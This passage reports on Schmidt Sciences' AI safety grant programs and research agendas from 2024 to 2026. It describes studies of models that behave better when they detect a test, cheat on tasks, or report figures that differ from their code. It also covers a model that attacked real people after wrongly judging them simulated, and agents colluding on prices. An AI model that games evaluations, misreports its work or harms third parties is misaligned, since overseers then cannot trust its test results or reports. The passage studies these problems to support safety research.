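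This goal may conflict with the projects on monitoring. If training only teaches a model not to write certain things down, the model may still have the knowledge, and supervisors lose a way to notice it. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) point out in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* that earlier research had found that training on the reasoning text can lead a model to hide its intentions. To establish that an unlearning method is good, researchers would have to show that it removes the knowledge itself.

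One of the 20 projects is about the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to behave differently when they know someone is watching, as it appears in reasoning models. Abdelnabi and Salem, both at Microsoft, published their paper on the effect in May 2025, while the foundation was still choosing whom to fund. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests, with one version naming a plausible website or organization and the other an obviously fictitious one. An LLM then marked the passages in which a model's reasoning suggested that it might be facing a test. The researchers used these passages to find a matching pattern in the model's internal numbers, and edited the model to strengthen or weaken that pattern.

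Before editing, 17.7% of responses from the model QwQ-32B showed signs of test awareness. Weakening the pattern reduced this to 0.8%, and strengthening it raised it to 57.9%. The effect on behavior was less consistent. With more test awareness, models carried out more of the harmful tasks that were obviously hypothetical. On realistic tasks, the results differed between models. Qwen3-32B carried out twice as many harmful ones when Abdelnabi and Salem reduced its test awareness.

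A safety test can therefore overstate the danger if a model complies because nothing seems to be at stake, or understate it if a model behaves well because it detects a test. Because the error can go either way, testers cannot apply a standard correction to the score. The edits may have changed more about the models than their test awareness, and all three models had about 32 billion parameters, so the numbers may not apply to larger systems. The version published at the NeurIPS conference, *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, reports that test awareness also affected how far models went along with stereotypes.

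### The Alignment Project

On July 30, 2025, the foundation announced that it was joining the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers and users intend. In March, the foundation had excluded broad alignment theory unless it concerned inference-time compute, but the new fund had no such restriction.

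The partners planned to provide up to $20 million, with computing power and grants of up to $1.3 million per project. They also planned to seek venture capital for companies developing safety tools. The partners included Canada's AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, two British public funders (UK Research and Innovation and ARIA), Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund. Schmidt Sciences (2025) does not include the foundation's own share of the money. At the maximum grant size, $20 million would pay for about 15 projects, each with more than twice what the foundation offered in its own call.

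The advisory board had four members: Zico Kolter, Yoshua Bengio, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln. Schmidt Sciences had already funded Kolter and Bengio. The fund raised the same question about independence as the foundation's own program, because Kolter was on OpenAI's board and Anthropic was one of the fund's partners.

Mark Greaves, the foundation's executive director of AI and advanced computing, spoke for it in the announcement and called keeping AI aligned with human values "the great scientific challenge of our time". This was a stronger statement than any Feldman had made about AI safety in the February release.

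### Feldman's statements in 2025

Feldman appears to have said nothing in public that year about reasoning models or the Alignment Project, but he described the foundation's general approach in *Catalysts of Discovery* (2025), a special issue of the science magazine Nautilus about projects that Schmidt Sciences supports. He said the foundation looked for opportunities driven by science and encouraged "early use of productive technologies" and work across disciplines, countries and scientific cultures.

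This is close to what he argued in 2019, and the issue includes examples, such as archaeologists who want to train AI to find Roman forts in aerial photographs. It is also promotional, coming from an opening note co-written by Carlie Wiener, the foundation's communications director, who sits on the magazine's board of advisors. Wendy Schmidt is the only one of the foundation's leaders to mention safety in connection with new technology. She says in a closing piece that the foundation's programs seek to "understand, apply, and ensure the safety of" technologies that are changing the world.

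Feldman did mention the safety program in a signed letter for Schmidt Sciences' *2025 Impact Report*, written as the foundation completed its second year. He listed the foundation's significant milestones, including "implementing a Science of Trustworthy AI program" (the program's new name), a new observatory system, and more support for scientists at pivotal moments in their careers. The letter covers the whole foundation in a few paragraphs, and he did not say which risks from AI the program was meant to reduce.

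## A wider safety agenda and Feldman's Oxford lecture, 2026

By March 2026 Schmidt Sciences had opened a much broader call for safety research than its first two. Schmidt Sciences' unsigned agenda for the call, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, begins by arguing that the most advanced AI development "resembles alchemy more than a mature science". Developers add data and computing power, train for longer, and hope the properties they want will appear.

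The comparison is a little harsh, since developers can forecast fairly well how much better a larger model will predict text. But they have no comparable way to forecast whether it will deceive a user or ignore an instruction when it works as an agent, and the foundation wants researchers to find one.

### Misalignment

Most of the agenda concerns misalignment, a gap between what an AI system reliably steers toward and what its developers or users intend. The foundation infers a system's goal from its behavior, especially under pressure or in new conditions, and leaves open what produces that behavior. A model that seems to pursue a goal may be planning, or it may be following a shortcut that happened to work in training. Knowing which helps predict what the model will do if something blocks its usual route. A model that plans may look for another route, while one that relies on a shortcut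 may fail.

Misalignment can arise in two ways. One is what the agenda calls misspecification, in which developers reward the wrong thing. For example, if a company trains a tutoring model by rewarding it whenever pupils rate a lesson highly, and pupils prefer praise to correction, the model will learn to flatter them.

Now suppose that the pupils in training gave high ratings only to lessons that taught them something. The ratings are then a good measure of teaching, but a model that aims to please pupils will earn the same reward as one that aims to teach them. The training data doesn't determine which of the two the company gets, and the company will find out only when pupils who just want the answers use the model. This problem is called underspecification. The change in pupils is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained or tested in and those it is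 used in.

The agenda's first aim is to describe such failures, explain how training causes them, and predict them before release. One of its questions is about emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. Another is whether a model can come to treat "passing evals" (passing safety tests) as a substitute for being safe.

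The second aim is to develop better ways to test and correct models. The foundation says current methods often improve behavior only in familiar conditions. It wants methods that change what systems learn, "not just what they say", and asks what evidence would show that a method had done so.

### Why a safety test can mislead

The foundation wants tests with both construct validity and predictive validity. A test has construct validity if it measures the property its makers say it measures. A test of honesty might ask a model about common misconceptions and count every false answer as a lie. A model that knows more facts would then score as more honest, even if it were just as willing to mislead people.

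A test has predictive validity if its results predict how a model behaves in real use. A test can lose this validity if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests, and misbehaves in 1% of the tests it recognizes and in 10% of all other situations. Testers will see it misbehave 1.9% of the time (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%). In real use, if it never mistakes a real task for a test, it will misbehave 10% of the time, about five times as often.

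Running more tests of the same kind would only make the 1.9% estimate more precise. If the next version of the model recognizes 99% of tests and is otherwise the same, the measured rate falls to about 1.1%. The developer could then report that misbehavior had dropped by more than 40%, even though nothing had changed for users.

The agenda covers the question of when models change their behavior because they are being tested, and cites Abdelnabi and Salem's work on the Hawthorne effect. Evidence from newer models suggests that the problem has grown. On December 2, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a summary of its pre-release tests of models. In one of those tests, according to the Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. In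 *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind the summary, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many properties that let supervisors monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

The 96% and the 90% in the example are different quantities. A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, and if it considers this just as often in real use, doing so doesn't help it tell the two apart. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, an earlier study by Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), therefore examined both how inclined models were to distinguish tests from real use and how well they could do so. Testers also need to know how much the suspicion changes a model's behavior.

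Anthropic has published some evidence on that. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, it used interpretability tools to look for internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test. In 43% of transcripts, an automated judge connected those signs to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema, who reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), objects that Anthropic gave little idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a fair criticism, since nobody can correct the test results without that information.

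In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured the size of the effect in a small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, using a task that offers the model an obvious chance to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line had almost no effect on the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The fivefold difference is close to the one in the invented example, but it comes from a single artificial task, chosen because it gave the most telling result in earlier work. The researcher did the study in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

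Models can also mistake a real situation for a simulated one. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people uninvolved in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests that it thinks nothing is real. Otherwise, testers might dismiss behavior that a mistaken model would repeat on real people.

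These results support Schmidt Sciences' decision to be strict about new tests. Its call for proposals lists benchmarks and evaluations "without a credible validity argument" among the common reasons for rejecting an application. This standard, at least as written, is higher than the one the program's first grantees had to meet.

### Judging work that people cannot check

The agenda's third aim concerns tasks that human supervisors cannot judge directly. If a model writes a million lines of code or a proof that no available mathematician can follow, its developer must still decide whether to reward it, and its users must decide whether to rely on it. Amplified oversight refers to methods that let weaker supervisors, human or machine, judge the work of a more capable AI system.

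One such method is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. The judge may be unable to read a million lines of code, but can check the one line that a debater says is faulty. The method works if flaws are hard to find but easy to confirm, and if a debater defending the truth can usually expose a false argument. Another is to break a hard task into pieces small enough for the supervisor to check. This fails when each piece looks fine but the problem lies in how they fit together.

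Developers could also use several AI judges, but the benefit depends on whether the judges make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 10% of errors independently, all three will miss only one error in 1,000. If they were trained on similar data, they may all miss the same 10%, in which case the second and third judges add nothing. The foundation asks which designs still work when the judges' errors are correlated.

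Most work on amplified oversight has been theoretical, and the foundation wants experiments. Researchers can run these now by choosing questions with known answers and giving the judge less information than the debaters have. It is harder to tell whether a method that works in this artificial setup will still work when the judge really does know less than the debaters and nobody knows the answer. The foundation also invites research on supervising models that are already in use.

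The rest of the third aim is about groups of agents. One danger is collusion. For example, two shops might each use an agent that sets prices to maximize profit. If each agent learns that the other matches its price cuts, both may settle on high prices without being told to collude. A safety test of either agent alone would reveal nothing wrong. The foundation asks how to detect collusion, how failures spread from one system to another, and how to trace an agent's actions back to a person or organization that can answer for them.

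### What changed from 2024 to 2026

The foundation widened the program in each of its three statements of scope.

| | September 2024 draft | March 2025 call | 2026 agenda and call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Testing and evaluating LLMs | Models that reason at length before answering | Misalignment, better tests and corrections, oversight, groups of agents |
| New methods for making models safer | Out | In | In, except safeguards such as input and output filters |
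| Catastrophic risk | Out | In if tied to inference-time compute | Partly in; no weapons or self-replication tests that need security clearance or dangerous materials |
| Attacking models to find weaknesses | Out | Mostly out if it relied on people | In if tied to the basic science of robustness |
| Policy and governance | Out | Out | Out |
| Largest grant | $500,000 (first awards) | $500,000 | $5 million or more |

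The main additions are amplified oversight and the study of misalignment in general, whether or not it involves long reasoning. The exclusion of catastrophic risk, which used to be complete, is now fairly narrow.

Apart from policy, the excluded subjects include watermarking, product development, and bias research unrelated to the agenda's questions. Projects solely on interpretability are also excluded, but only because the foundation has started a separate pilot program for them. Excluding filters fits the stated aim of changing what models learn, since a filter blocks a bad answer without changing the model.

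Schmidt Sciences does not explain in the agenda why it widened the scope. It offers something like a reason only for amplified oversight, writing that models are now capable enough for researchers to study the methods by experiment. The change seems to have come fairly late. In November 2025, *Braver, Newer Science* (Mahesh, 2025), by a colleague of Feldman's at the foundation, still described the program almost exactly as the launch release had, as developing methods for testing and evaluating LLMs, though Mahesh may have reused an old description. Alarming new results or dissatisfaction with the first two rounds may have prompted the change, but the foundation has published nothing that would confirm either.

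The grants grew along with the scope. Applicants could ask for up to $1 million, or for between $1 million and $5 million or more, over one to three years. Applications were due by May 17, 2026. Schmidt Sciences said it was most interested in ambitious proposals for the larger grants, and preferred teams from several laboratories. Grantees could also get computing power, access to commercial models, and help from software engineers at the Virtual Institute for Scientific Software, which Feldman had promoted in 2022. A $5 million grant could pay for experiments on training that the first round's grants were too small to cover.

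### The multi-agent call and the missing awards

Schmidt Sciences also joined the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm Google.org, and ARIA in a funding call on groups of agents, with a deadline of August 8. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* offers up to $300,000 for exploratory work and up to $1 million for larger projects, over one or two years. Schmidt Sciences runs the process.

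The call concentrates on agents that work for different people or organizations. A company that runs a team of agents can monitor and shut down all of them, but nobody can do that when one firm's purchasing agent negotiates with another firm's sales agent over shared infrastructure. Each firm may also have good reason to hide what its agent knows. The funders therefore want research on trustworthy infrastructure as well as on the agents. One idea behind the call, from ARIA, is that agents could make secure contracts with each other without an intermediary.

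Applicants must also explain why the market will not solve their problem. This condition is sensible because companies that sell agents already have a reason to prevent failures that would drive away customers. They have much less reason to prevent harm to third parties, or harm that arises only when their agents interact with a competitor's.

Google's part in the call raises the question of independence again, since Google develops agents itself. The three papers that inspired the call also come from three of its funders: the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind and ARIA. The funders may well have chosen the right problems, but researchers who think the main danger is elsewhere would find it harder to get money from this call.

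The foundation expected to choose the winners of its own call in the summer and those of the joint call in the autumn. No awards from either call appeared on Schmidt Sciences' *News and Updates* page in early October, or among the news on its home page in late November. This is only weak evidence of a delay, because the news page also omits the 2025 reasoning-model awards. Universities can also be slow to announce grants. Tech Policy Lab did not announce Aylin Caliskan's award from the 2025 round until April 2026.

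The Alignment Project has made more visible progress. AISI has announced the project's first 60 grants and £12 million in new funding, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI and Microsoft have joined as partners, so the fund now depends on more of the companies whose models its grantees may study.

### Feldman at Oxford

On June 17, 2026, between the deadlines of the two calls, Feldman gave a public lecture at Oxford's Sheldonian Theatre, "Steering the Disruption: AI's Transformation of Science and the Role of Philanthropy". The university did not stream it but promised to post a recording. Two days later, its page had only the abstract from before the event. The abstract is unsigned, so it is good evidence of Feldman's chosen subject but weaker evidence of what he said about it.

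According to the abstract, science faces a "dual challenge" of using AI to speed up genuine discovery while preserving "the rigor and authority that give science its credibility". It also says that Schmidt Sciences recognizes both the opportunities and the "destabilising effects" of AI in every area of research. The abstract gives equal weight to the possibility that AI will do damage, whereas in his 2019 interview Feldman had presented automation mostly as a help to rigor, because it would leave better records for others to use in replicating the work.

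It does not describe the damage, but a hypothetical example shows one way the damage could happen. Suppose the laboratories in a small field produce 20 results a year, one in ten of them wrong, and other groups have time to repeat all 20. With AI, the laboratories produce 200 results a year with the same error rate, but the other groups can still repeat only 20. About 18 wrong results a year then go unchecked. The field also makes many more real discoveries, but its members have less reason to trust any particular result.

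Mahesh, also at the foundation, had raised related questions in his slides the previous November. He asked whether AI improves the diversity of scientists' ideas and the quality of their code as well as their productivity, and how to maintain trust in science in a world of "swarms of agents". Feldman may not share these questions, but they suggest what "destabilising" might mean.

The abstract describes a risk to the credibility of science and does not mention misalignment or the safety program, though Feldman may still have discussed them in the hour-long talk. Scientific credibility and AI safety also overlap. When peralice looked closely at some of Fable 5.2's solutions, the numbers the model reported using differed slightly from those in its code. This is deception in a safety test, and it would make the methods section false in laboratory research.

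The other half of the lecture's argument is that philanthropy has a "unique opportunity" to steer the change toward broad benefits. Foundations can pay for things that companies and universities tend to neglect, such as replication and shared data, but they are small next to the companies building AI. Mahesh asks in a set of slides what philanthropy should do about the "enormous private capital" entering the field, and whether academic AI research risks becoming irrelevant. Feldman had a stake in the claim about philanthropy's opportunity, as the head of a foundation that paid for both the lecture and the Oxford fellowship program behind it.

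The foundation also funded AI research outside the safety agenda in 2026, which gives some idea of what steering means in practice. In January it awarded more than $3 million for research on how AI affects jobs, and in October it gave $10 million to a large research program on AI and the humanities.

The largest of these awards went to AI2050, a fellowship program that began in 2022 and supports researchers working on a list of hard problems in AI. The 2026 group has 28 fellows, 22 of them early in their careers, who will share up to $16 million over three years, according to Kohlhaas (2026), in *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows*. Akari Asai of Carnegie Mellon will study how AI agents can support discovery and judge scientific claims by the evidence, which is close to the subject of Feldman's lecture. Two of her colleagues will work on problems from the safety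 agenda. Andrea Bajcsy wants robots to predict the consequences of their actions and ask for help, and Daniel Fried will look for ways for agents to verify each other's commitments through a process people can follow.
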